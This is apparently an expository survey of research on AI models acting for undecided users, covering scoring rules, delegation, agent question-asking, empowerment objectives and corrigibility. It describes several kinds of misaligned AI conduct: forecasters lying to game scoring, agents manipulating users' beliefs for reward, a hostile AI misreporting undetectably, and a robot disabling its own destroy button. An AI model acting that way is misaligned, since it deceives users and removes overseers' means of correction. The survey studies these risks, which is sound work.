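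Suppose Alice and Bob are considering opening a bakery that would earn them 100 if it succeeded and lose them 50 if it failed. Alice gives success a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. Under Alice's belief, the bakery is worth 85, which the planner's caution reduces to about 70 at a λ of 100. Under Bob's, the best policy is not to open it, which is worth 0. In Mudekereza's model, the planner chooses whichever set of beliefs gives the best policy the highest value. It therefore adopts Alice's belief alone, because adding Bob's could lower the worst-case value but never raise it.

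Brunnermeier and colleagues require the planner to consider every mixture of the two beliefs. Mudekereza shows that this planner ranks policies exactly as it would if it considered only the two beliefs themselves, because every policy looks worst under one of them.

The bakery example gives some reason for caution about the theorem, however. The planner worries that people are deluded, yet it adopts the optimist's belief because that belief makes the planner's own plans look best. We seem to learn more from this result about this way of selecting beliefs than about whether an agent should follow one person. Mudekereza does find conditions under which the planner combines beliefs. The members must have different tastes, and each must find a range of probabilities plausible. If Alice's range goes down to exactly 0.5 and Bob's goes up to exactly 0.5, the planner adopts 0.5, the one belief they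 share. If the ranges don't meet, it has to ignore one of them.

Probability ranges can also produce misleading agreement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians comparing a reform with the status quo. The reform gives the first politician 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and gives the second politician the reverse. Both think the probability of the first state is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each finds some probability plausible at which they would expect to benefit from the reform. But the first politician is relying on a high probability of the first state and the second on a low one, and the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total in either state. An agent that took their shared hesitation as a reason to doubt the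 status quo would repeat the pillow mistake, even though the politicians' beliefs are identical.

If the politicians want the same thing, their hesitation deserves more weight. Suppose the reform gives each of them 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worth having only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. One politician puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither can endorse the reform, yet earlier rules for combining beliefs would let a planner adopt 0.8 and go ahead. Kurata and Nakamura's rule prevents this by requiring the planner to keep at least one mixture of every pair of plausible beliefs, one from each politician. For the pair 0.6 and 0.3, the planner must keep some probability in that range, where the reform has an expected loss.

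A planner with such a range still needs a way to choose when the range doesn't settle which policy is best. If it judges each policy by its worst case, it may later want to abandon its plan, like the agent that bet on Ellsberg's urn. As a remedy for a planner with a panel of disagreeing experts, *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) proposes replacing the experts' opinions with mixtures of what each would believe after the next piece of news. An agent could do this for Alice and Bob only if it asked them, before the news arrived, how each would respond to it.

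## An assistant that can ask, or rely on its own estimate

Asking takes up a user's time, and her answer may be no better than a guess. We can use the solar-panel example to calculate how good the answer has to be. The user can afford ten panels, and other people own 54 green ones and 36 blue ones. If she matches their proportions by buying six green and four blue, she gets 10% of the energy under either sun. Suppose the agent asks her how likely a green sun is, and she is equally likely to say 0.9 or 0.3.

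Suppose her answers are well calibrated, so that a green sun has a 90% chance when she says 0.9 and a 30% chance when she says 0.3. The agent should then buy 10 green panels after the first answer, for an expected share of 0.9 × 15.6% = 14.1%, and 10 blue panels after the second, for an expected share of 0.7 × 21.7% = 15.2%. On average she gets about 14.6%. But if her answers are noise, and the chance of a green sun is 0.6 whatever she says, the same purchases give her 9.4% and 8.7%, or about 9.0% on average.

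| What the agent does with her answer | Expected share if her answers are calibrated | Expected share if they are noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and matches | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gives it a quarter of the weight | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| Follows it completely | 14.6% | 9.0% |

In the middle row, the agent blends her belief with everyone else's, as a fractional Kelly bettor does. It acts on 0.675 when she says 0.9 and on 0.525 when she says 0.3, so it still buys 10 green panels in the first case but buys 2 green and 8 blue in the second.

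An agent that must either follow her completely or ignore her should follow her if there is more than about a 17% chance that her answers are calibrated. This threshold is low, but it is based only on average outcomes. Even if her answers are calibrated, following them leaves her with no electricity 20% of the time, which never happens if the agent matches.

Asking is pointless if no answer would change the purchase. If her answer could only be 0.7 or 0.9, an agent that trusts her should buy 10 green panels either way. An agent that makes a hundred small purchases a day would soon annoy her if it asked about each one, and the annoyance would outweigh the value of the answers.

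### Paying for an honest answer

A user has a good reason to tell her own agent what she really believes, because the agent will spend her money accordingly, but people who share an agent may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Alice gives a green sun a probability of 0.9, Bob gives it 0.3, and their agent acts on the average. Alice can raise the average from 0.6 to 0.65 by claiming to be certain of green, and Bob can lower it to 0.45 by claiming to be certain of blue.

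A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for forecasts under which nobody can expect to earn more by misreporting their beliefs. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who believes *p* and reports *r* can expect a score of

*p* ln(*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*),

which is highest when *r* equals *p*. Someone who believes 0.9 expects −0.33 if she says so, −0.47 if she says 0.99 and −0.55 if she says 0.6. (The score is never positive, so the agent would have to add a fixed payment.) Paying people in proportion to the probability itself would not work, because the same person would then do best by claiming certainty.

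A scoring rule can't give the user a belief she doesn't have. Suppose her probability that the sun is green is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, and she chooses her answer by maximin. She should say 0.5, which scores −0.69 whether the sun is green or blue, because any other answer could score lower. An agent that treated 0.5 as her actual probability would then buy about 1 green panel and 9 blue ones, so her caution about the payment would result in a large bet on a blue sun.

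### When a forecast decides what happens

The logarithmic rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but many forecasts lead someone to act in a way that can change it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it.

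No forecast for these patients can be right. If an AI predicts that 90% will die, they get the extra care and only 20% die, but if it predicts 20%, they don't get the care and 90% die. The forecast with the best expected score is 70%, which is just low enough for the unit to withhold the care. An AI that maximised its score well would therefore predict 70%, and 90% of the patients would die.

The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the option with fewer predicted deaths. An honest AI would forecast a 20% risk of death with extra care and 90% without it, so the unit would give the care, and the AI could expect a logarithmic score of −0.50. But if the AI claimed that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the unit would withhold the care, and the AI could expect −0.33 for its accurate forecast of 90%. The AI scores better by lying because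 a 90% risk leaves less uncertainty than a 20% risk.

Hudson cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule which treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single forecaster. Hudson proposes using at least two. With two AIs, each one's reward is its own score minus the other's, so neither gains by steering the unit towards predictable deaths. The unit also acts on the more favourable forecast for each option. If one AI lies about the extra care, the other can tell the truth, and the unit will then provide the care and see that the first AI's forecast was badly wrong. Hudson's main proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities.

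A personal assistant could have the same problem. If its developer rewards it for predicting how satisfied its user will be with a holiday, it has a reason to steer her towards the hotel she visits every year.

### What investors say and what they hold

People don't always act on the beliefs they state. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) found that a change in investors' beliefs doesn't predict when they will trade, but when they do trade, it affects what they buy or sell and how much.

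The investors were American clients of the fund manager Vanguard, and held more than half a million dollars there on average. Vanguard surveyed them every two months, and Giglio and colleagues compared 46,419 responses from February 2017 to June 2020 with the clients' holdings. Investors who expected the stock market to return one percentage point more over the next year held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolios in shares. A standard model with no taxes, trading costs or inattention implies a difference of about 6 points for someone with a realistic dislike of risk.

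Suppose a client with $100,000 raises her forecast from 5% to 10%. An agent that followed the model would move about $31,000 into shares. In the survey, people whose forecasts were five percentage points higher held only about $3,500 more in shares per $100,000 invested.

Part of this gap exists because beliefs are hard to measure. People in the survey gave their forecast for the next year twice, once as a single number and once as probabilities for five ranges of returns, and the correlation between the two was only 0.49. When Giglio and colleagues corrected for this measurement error, the 0.7 rose to about 1.2. Taxes, infrequent trading and inattention explain some of the rest. The figure was about 3.6 for investors who traded often, checked their accounts often, used tax-advantaged accounts and were extremely confident in their forecasts, though this estimate is very imprecise.

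An agent that acts on its clients' forecasts helps them if they hold too few shares because they forget to trade. But if they hold few shares because they don't trust their forecasts, the agent takes a risk they had chosen to avoid. The survey gives some support to the second explanation, since the figure was about 0.8 for people with little confidence in their forecasts and 1.4 for people with a great deal. An agent should therefore ask clients what they expect and how sure they are.

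These results come from a comparison of different investors, not from a trial of agents that act on what clients say. Only 2.5% to 4% of people replied to their first invitation, and those who did were richer and traded more than those who didn't.

### An agent that can change the answer

An agent that acts on its user's beliefs may have a reason to change them. Suppose a developer scores the panel-buying agent by its user's expected share of the energy, calculated with her own probability. Matching scores 10%. If the agent convinces her that the chance of a green sun is 1% and buys 10 blue panels, it scores 21.5%. Convincing her that green is 99% likely would score only 15.5%, so the agent does best by promoting the colour that other people have neglected. If the true chance of green is 60%, her expected share with the 10 blue panels is actually 8.7%.

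Training that rewards an agent for purchases that please its users at the time could favour agents that make their users overconfident, even if no one intends this. The developer could avoid the problem by rewarding the agent for the energy the user actually gets, but would have to wait ten years to measure it. The developer could also base the reward on the probability the user held before the agent said anything, but an undecided user had none.

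*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and humans persuade people, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

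The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who voted on which issues to use, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made its messages about as short and as slow as a debater's.

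Persuasion depended more on the number of factual claims than on whether they were true. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

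When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This fading does little to protect a panel buyer, because a manipulative agent needs her to believe in a blue sun only until it has bought the panels.

The experiments measured opinions about policy rather than probabilities, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. They don't show that an assistant will try to change its user's mind while working for her, or how far it could move her estimate of a fact when her own money depends on it. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), and an undecided user may well be one of them.

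As a precaution, the agent can ask for the user's opinion before giving her any information, and keep the question short. Short messages reduce an AI's influence but don't remove it, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Leaving the choice to the AI

If a user's answers are unreliable or too easy to influence, her agent could rely on its own estimate instead. By the same arithmetic, she gets 14.6% of the energy on average if the agent's estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 are calibrated, and 9.0% if they are noise. But she also has to consider the agent's goals and abilities.

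*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by its accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its alignment (how closely its goals match the principal's) and its reach (the range of decisions and options available to it).

Letting an agent make every decision requires extraordinary trust from its principal, even if it shares her goals exactly. Whenever the principal learned that the agent expected some quantity to be at least a certain size, she would have to expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's goals might differ from hers, she would also have to agree with it about which of any two options was better, once she knew what it believed and wanted.

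Letting the agent make one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and knows that her agent is badly underconfident. The agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 whenever it is going to rain, and 0.4 whenever it isn't. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it rains. If she decides for herself, she will break even on average. Her agent will buy the ticket exactly when it is going to rain, so delegating earns her 25 cents on average.

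If the ticket costs 90 cents, however, the agent will never buy it, because even a forecast of 0.6 is too low to justify the price. The user should instead ask for the forecast and decide for herself, since she knows that rain is certain when the forecast is 0.6. So a user who understands her AI's typical mistakes can gain more from its estimate than from its decision.

An agent's access to more options can justify delegation even if the agent is no better informed than its principal. Suppose a principal and her agent each come across sealed boxes at random, know what each kind of box might contain, and open a box unless they would lose by it on average. The principal has access to three kinds and can expect to gain 0.67 per box. Her agent has access to the same three kinds and two better ones, so it can expect to gain 1.9. She should delegate even if it charges her a fee of 1 for every box.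 A trading agent might have a similar advantage if it can trade while its client is asleep. But an agent's additional options can also be worse ones. If it can borrow money, for example, it can lose more than the client has.

The model is harder to apply to an undecided user, because it assumes that the principal has an exact probability for everything, including what the agent believes and wants. If she delegates, she no longer needs a probability for a green sun, but she does need several about the AI's beliefs and aims. This could still be an improvement, because she can check the AI's forecasts on other subjects. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but say this becomes less practical as the stakes rise. An AI with hidden aims could also forecast honestly for years and mislead her only when it had a lot to gain.

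### An AI that may be hostile

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study an AI that is either entirely on its designer's side or entirely opposed to them. Suppose a risky treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. Helping a patient counts as 1, harming one as −1 and leaving one untreated as 0, so without further information the doctors should treat nobody. The doctors give the AI data that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask it how many patients in each group the treatment would help.

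In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need the treatment and the AI reports this, so the doctors score 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the AI claims that two thirds of the larger group need the treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the share of patients the doctors already know need the treatment, so they can't detect the lie. They treat the whole larger group, harm everyone in it and score −0.6.

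In a 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Liang let the doctors decide in advance how many patients to treat. If the AI has to select exactly 40% of them, the best score is still 0.4, but the worst improves to −0.4. Giving the AI less influence then reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by equal amounts. Doctors who give the worst case more than half the weight should therefore ignore the AI, and those who give it less than half should rely on it fully.

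The doctors can get a better trade-off by restricting the AI's data. Suppose they give it only data that can never put a patient's chance of benefiting below 30%. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, the AI should then select one patient in seven, for a best score of 0.14 and a worst of −0.06. The possible loss is smaller than the possible gain because even the worst-chosen patient has a 30% chance of benefiting.

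Restrictions like this work best where the treatment helps about half of the patients. In another example, a hospital knows that 52% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75 and 10% of those over 75 need a procedure. As the hospital becomes more worried about the worst case, it should stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest last.

A panel buyer could limit her AI in a similar way by letting it move only one panel away from matching, to 7 green and 3 blue or to 5 of each. If the chance of green is 0.6, her expected share rises from 10% to 11.8% when the AI always moves in the right direction and falls to 8.2% when it always moves in the wrong one. With no limit, an AI that always moved in the right direction would get her 18.1%, and one that always moved in the wrong direction would leave her with nothing. The more discretion she gives the AI, the more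 she risks for each percentage point she might gain.

Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AI to future work. An agent that generally serves its client but favours its developer's funds may be more common than one that aims to ruin her.

### How often agents ask

Unless its user tells it to seek approval for every step, an agent has to decide when to ask, and models differ greatly in how often they do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on workplace tasks with missing information, for 100 sessions each. The models could question the user with a tool. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

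The models that asked tended to do so late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. Delay does harm if the agent can't undo its earlier steps. Suppose a panel-buying agent has already bought 5 green panels when its user gives a reliable answer of 0.3. The best it can do is add 5 blue ones, which gives her an expected share of 11.1%. If it had asked before buying any, she could have expected 15.2%.

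Asking more often is not always better. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five obstacles in each programming or database task, and the agent needs a separate question to resolve each one. The main measure combines the share of obstacles the agent asks about with the share of its questions that concern an obstacle. An agent that found all four obstacles in a task by asking 20 questions would score 0.33, while one that found three of them with three questions would score 0.86. Training models on a reward based on this measure improved their questions and helped them complete more tasks.

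Users also find some questions easier to answer than others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, which matched GPT-5-level performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The questions its simulated users could answer were mostly at a suitable technical level and about behaviour they could observe, not the program's internal state. An agent could likewise ask an undecided panel buyer which splits she would accept, instead of asking for a probability.

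An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the vagueness. Stating an assumption makes the most sense when the user can still reverse the decision. For example, the agent could buy 6 green panels and 4 blue ones, explain that it copied everyone else's mix, and tell the user she has a month to exchange them.

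An agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model information and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (2026), which adapts 48 tasks to study ambiguous and missing instructions, found that the same change of harness can lead one model to complete more tasks and another to complete fewer. A model that handles vague instructions well in one product may therefore handle them badly in another.

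These tests mostly hide information that the user is supposed to have. *LHAW* (2026), for example, measures how much an agent's performance improves with each question it asks, but the tool that answers the questions can see the original, complete instructions. A panel buyer with no opinion about the sun has nothing comparable to consult. An agent that pressed her for a number would count as having asked, even if she said 0.5 just to end the questioning and ended up with nine blue panels. To test how agents handle unsettled beliefs, researchers would need to include some simulated users who honestly reply that they don't know, and score what the agent does next.

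## An assistant trained to increase its user's power

An assistant may not need to know its user's beliefs or goals if its only task is to keep her able to act. Researchers have tried to train AI on this idea by measuring how much a person's actions can affect what happens next and rewarding the AI for increasing that measure.

### Measuring options in bits

The best-known measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the state of the world some time later. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give a formula equivalent to

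E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)].

A is what the person does, and S is the state that follows. H(S) is the entropy of S, or its unpredictability in bits, and H(S | A) is the unpredictability that remains once we know what she did. We take the maximum over all the ways she could choose among her actions.

One bit of empowerment is a free choice between two outcomes. A user with two working lamps can leave both off, light either one or light both, so she has four outcomes and 2 bits. A third lamp would give her eight outcomes and 3 bits. If the lamps went on and off at random whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero, although she would see just as many outcomes. A single switch that does the opposite of what she intends 10% of the time gives her about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

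The assistant can calculate all of this without knowing which lamp she wants to light, but it needs to know whether the lamps will work.

### Two lamps and a sun of unknown colour

Suppose each lamp runs on its own solar panel, and the assistant must buy two panels before anyone knows whether the sun will turn green or blue. Two green panels would light both lamps under a green sun and neither under a blue one. One panel of each colour would light exactly one lamp under either sun.

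| What the assistant buys | Green sun | Blue sun | Average at even odds | Score with a penalty for inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two green panels | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 bits |
| One green, one blue | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The sun's colour is part of the later state and the user can't affect it, so the empowerment formula averages over the two possible colours. If the colours are equally likely, the two purchases give equal empowerment. If the assistant thinks a green sun is even slightly more likely than a blue one, it buys two green panels. An assistant that maximises average empowerment needs no information about the user's goals, but it risks her electricity on its own belief about the sun.

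The last column uses a score from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). In the simplest case, we raise 2 to the power of minus the number of bits under each sun, average the results, and take minus the base-2 logarithm. Two green panels give 2 bits under one sun and 0 under the other, so the average of 1/4 and 1 is 0.625 and the score is 0.68 bits. One panel of each colour scores higher, at 1 bit, so the assistant hedges by choosing one of each.

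A parameter called ρ sets how heavily the score penalises uncertainty. In this example, the assistant buys two green panels only if it gives a green sun a probability above 1/(1 + 2^−ρ). That threshold is 67% when ρ is 1, 80% when ρ is 2 and 97% when ρ is 5. As ρ grows, the assistant's choices come closer to those of maximin.

Heitzig and Potham derive the form of their score from axioms that permit it to favour hedging, favour gambles or be a plain average. A developer who prefers hedging therefore has to build that preference in. Heitzig and Potham chose the version that favours hedging because they want an AI to reduce uncertainty.

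The developer could also keep the average and give the assistant a belief set. If the probability of a green sun is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, two green panels could be worth as little as 0.6 bits on average, and two blue ones as little as 0.4. One of each is always worth 1 bit, so an assistant using maximin would buy that pair.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with the more usual approach of inferring what a person wants. In their simulation, heavy blocks on a grid trapped a person who was trying to reach a particular square. The AI could move the blocks but didn't know the goal. One version guessed the goal from the person's movements, and another moved blocks to increase the number of positions that the person and the blocks could end up in.

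When the person started in the centre of the grid with a block on each side, guessing the goal worked perfectly if the AI had two candidate goals and one was correct. If the AI considered every square a possible goal, the person succeeded in only half of the 100 trials. If the AI had a short list that left out the true goal, the person succeeded in 55% of trials. The guessing AI sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The person then stopped beside it, which gave the AI no further clues.

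The empowering AI succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the AI guessed the goal from a short list that included it. The extra steps came from not knowing the goal. An undecided user resembles the person whose true goal isn't on the list, since she has no goal yet for the AI to infer.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An AI copilot that couldn't see the site shared the controls. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also received a reward for empowerment. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowering one.

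Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow for the game, so the researchers simulated ten random sequences of moves and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. The result therefore supports this rough substitute more directly than the formula itself. The players' impressions were less clear than their scores. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowering copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

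When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air can still go almost anywhere and landing uses up those options. An assistant that managed savings this way might never let its user buy a house, since the purchase would reduce what the user could do with the money later.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by counting goals instead of states. Their AI estimates her chance of achieving each of a wide range of goals she might have, if she tried, then squares these chances and adds them up. The logarithm of the total is her power in bits.

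Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals a person can reliably achieve. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a total of 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. If she instead chooses between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, she can achieve any of four goals with probability 1/2, so her total is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

The estimates also allow for human error. Heitzig and Potham's AI stops adding options when more would only confuse a person, whereas an AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer her as many as possible. In their model, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. A user with a β of 1 would get about two options, and one with a β of 3 would get about 19.

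The AI also has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a user gives the wrong order 10% of the time and slightly prefers to get what she wants sooner. By the formula in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, obeying at once gives each of her goals a value of 0.89, where 1 would mean certain and immediate success. Asking her to confirm once raises the value to 0.96, but asking twice lowers it slightly, because she may also make a mistake when confirming. A developer can use this calculation to decide how often an agent should ask, but it assumes that the user knows what she wants.

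Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a small grid where a locked door stood between one simulated person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. So the objective can produce useful help in a very simple world, but Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested it with real people or in large environments.

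The analysis of off switches is less reassuring. A robot that can disable both its pause button and its destroy button will usually disable only the destroy button. Destroying the robot would permanently deprive the user of its help, and the robot usually calculates that she would lose more power this way than the button gives her. If it thinks she depends on it heavily, it may disable the pause button too. A user who hasn't decided whether to trust her robot could therefore find that it has already removed one of her ways to stop it.

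### Finishing only the predictable text

Language models need a different method, because nobody can list everything a person might write next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant trained to write only the predictable parts of a text, such as routine computer code, and leave the important decisions to the person.

To build the training data, a language model estimates how likely each continuation is. The assistant learns to supply the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.77, but adding the fourth would lower it to 0.31, so the assistant writes only the first three.

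The threshold determines which decisions the assistant leaves to the user. Suppose she is writing an order for solar panels and the model gives "green" a probability of 0.6. An assistant with a threshold of 0.7 leaves the colour to her, but one with a threshold of 0.5 fills in "green", even though she has no opinion. The model's probabilities also depend on what other people usually write, so the assistant could give an undecided user the majority's view without her noticing.

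### When helping one person harms another

An assistant may increase its user's options by reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one simulated person while a bystander pursued goals in the same small grid. They generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes and compared the bystander's empowerment under each trained assistant with that under an assistant that acted at random.

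| What the assistant could do | Layouts where the bystander lost power: assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander lost power: assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. Some stopped on her goal, and others arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze her for three steps, it repeatedly did so as she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as noise. The empowering assistant calculated the user's options by assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

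They also proved a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose certain choices help the user but each leave the bystander at least half a bit worse off, and an assistant makes ten more of them than the random assistant would. Those extra choices lose her at least 5 bits, so if everything else the assistant does gains her at most 3, she ends up at least 2 bits worse off. The harm therefore depends on how often the assistant makes such choices as well as on whether the layout allows them.

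These figures depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left her there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one wouldn't have harmed her.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals.

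A sum can also hide one person's large loss. If the user and the bystander have 2 bits each, an action that gives the user 5 bits and leaves the bystander with none raises the sum from 4 to 5. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with the same kind of penalty for inequality that they use for uncertainty. With the inequality setting at 1, their formula lowers the score for this action from 1 bit to −0.04, so the assistant should avoid it. With two people, no gain for one can compensate for reducing the other from 1 bit to none. A user may not want to pay for an assistant that protects strangers this carefully, so developers or regulators might have to require that protection.

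### More options and a smaller share

Power in bits is an absolute measure, unlike the relative power that Taylor's solar-panel buyer wanted to protect. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a user can afford any of 8 houses, and her assistant makes her rich enough to afford any of 16, so her power rises from 3 bits to 4. If other buyers have meanwhile become much richer and will outbid her for all but two of the 16, she really has only 1 bit.

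The assistant will notice this only if its model of the world includes the other buyers. Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for how other people behave, so in principle it falls when other buyers outbid the user. Matching them would then be one way to keep the measure from falling. But an assistant that forecasts the user's wealth well and ignores the other buyers could report steady progress while she falls behind them.

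An AI can also gain more power than the person it helps. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that shares all its research findings, some of which only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if the person also becomes more powerful. One reason to worry is that their measure estimates what the person can achieve given how the robot plans to behave. If the robot could seize the person's house but doesn't plan to, that ability doesn't lower the person's score until the plan changes.

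### Whose model of the world

All these calculations use the assistant's own model. An assistant that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a green sun will buy two green panels when ρ is 1, despite the penalty for uncertainty. It could use the odds implied by other people's purchases instead, but the developer would have to tell it to.

Its model of the user matters just as much. If her β is 3 but the assistant thinks it is 1, she gets two options instead of 19. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and so lead to wishful thinking about how people will behave. For example, an assistant that expects its user never to change her mind will place little value on a panel she can return.

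Even the list of possible goals can reverse an assistant's decision. Suppose the two suns are equally likely, and we measure the user's power before the sun changes as the base-2 logarithm of the sum of her squared chances of reaching each goal. If her possible goals are the four combinations of lamps, the assistant gambles on two green panels, which give her 0.81 bits. One panel of each colour gives her only 0.58, because she can't know which lamp will work. If the list doesn't distinguish the lamps, and her goals are just to have none, one or two lit, the assistant hedges with one panel of each colour, which gives her 1 bit, compared with 0.58 for two green panels.

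### Keeping the user able to correct the assistant

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a narrower aim in 2024. In *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), he argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe this as building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them.

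Much of the argument depends on the word "singular". Suppose an assistant values both profit and obedience, and its user tells it to stop halfway through a trade. If the trade is profitable enough, the assistant may ignore the order. The assistant Harms proposes would make money only because its user had asked it to, so it would have no separate reason to continue. It should also leave the user's destroy button alone, because her power to correct it matters more to it than the help she would lose by pressing the button.

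The proposal remains largely untested. In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, such as benchmarks or training runs. He had proposed a mathematical measure for simple problems but has since reported a critical flaw in it. *AI Corrigibility Debate* sets out his disagreement with Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, who doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave better on a sufficiently early attempt. A bad enough failure on that attempt might leave nobody able to correct it.

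Manipulation is a harder problem for this proposal, and Harms considers it the hard part of corrigibility. Suppose the assistant convinces an undecided user that the sun will turn blue and then waits for instructions. She orders blue panels, and it obeys. She could have stopped the purchase at any time, but the assistant had already determined what she would order. Measuring her empowerment wouldn't reveal this either, because two working lamps count as 2 bits whoever decided which one she would light.

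Developers could try to make other goals corrigible instead. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to convert nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could also prevent changes to its goal without losing reward, and it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Actually preventing a change wouldn't raise that prediction, so the AI has no reason to resist one. Hudson also makes the AI consider one decision at a time, so that it doesn't plan around later changes. In tests, the method produced corrigible behaviour in agents in simulated grids and in language models prompted to follow it.

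Hudson's method needs a starting goal, but for an undecided panel buyer that goal could be to match everyone else's purchases. The assistant would then buy 6 green panels and 4 blue ones, and accept a new instruction once she had an opinion. Harms's proposal gives less guidance before she has one. An assistant that only keeps its user able to correct it can ask her about the panels or choose ones she can return, but if she never answers, it still has to buy panels.

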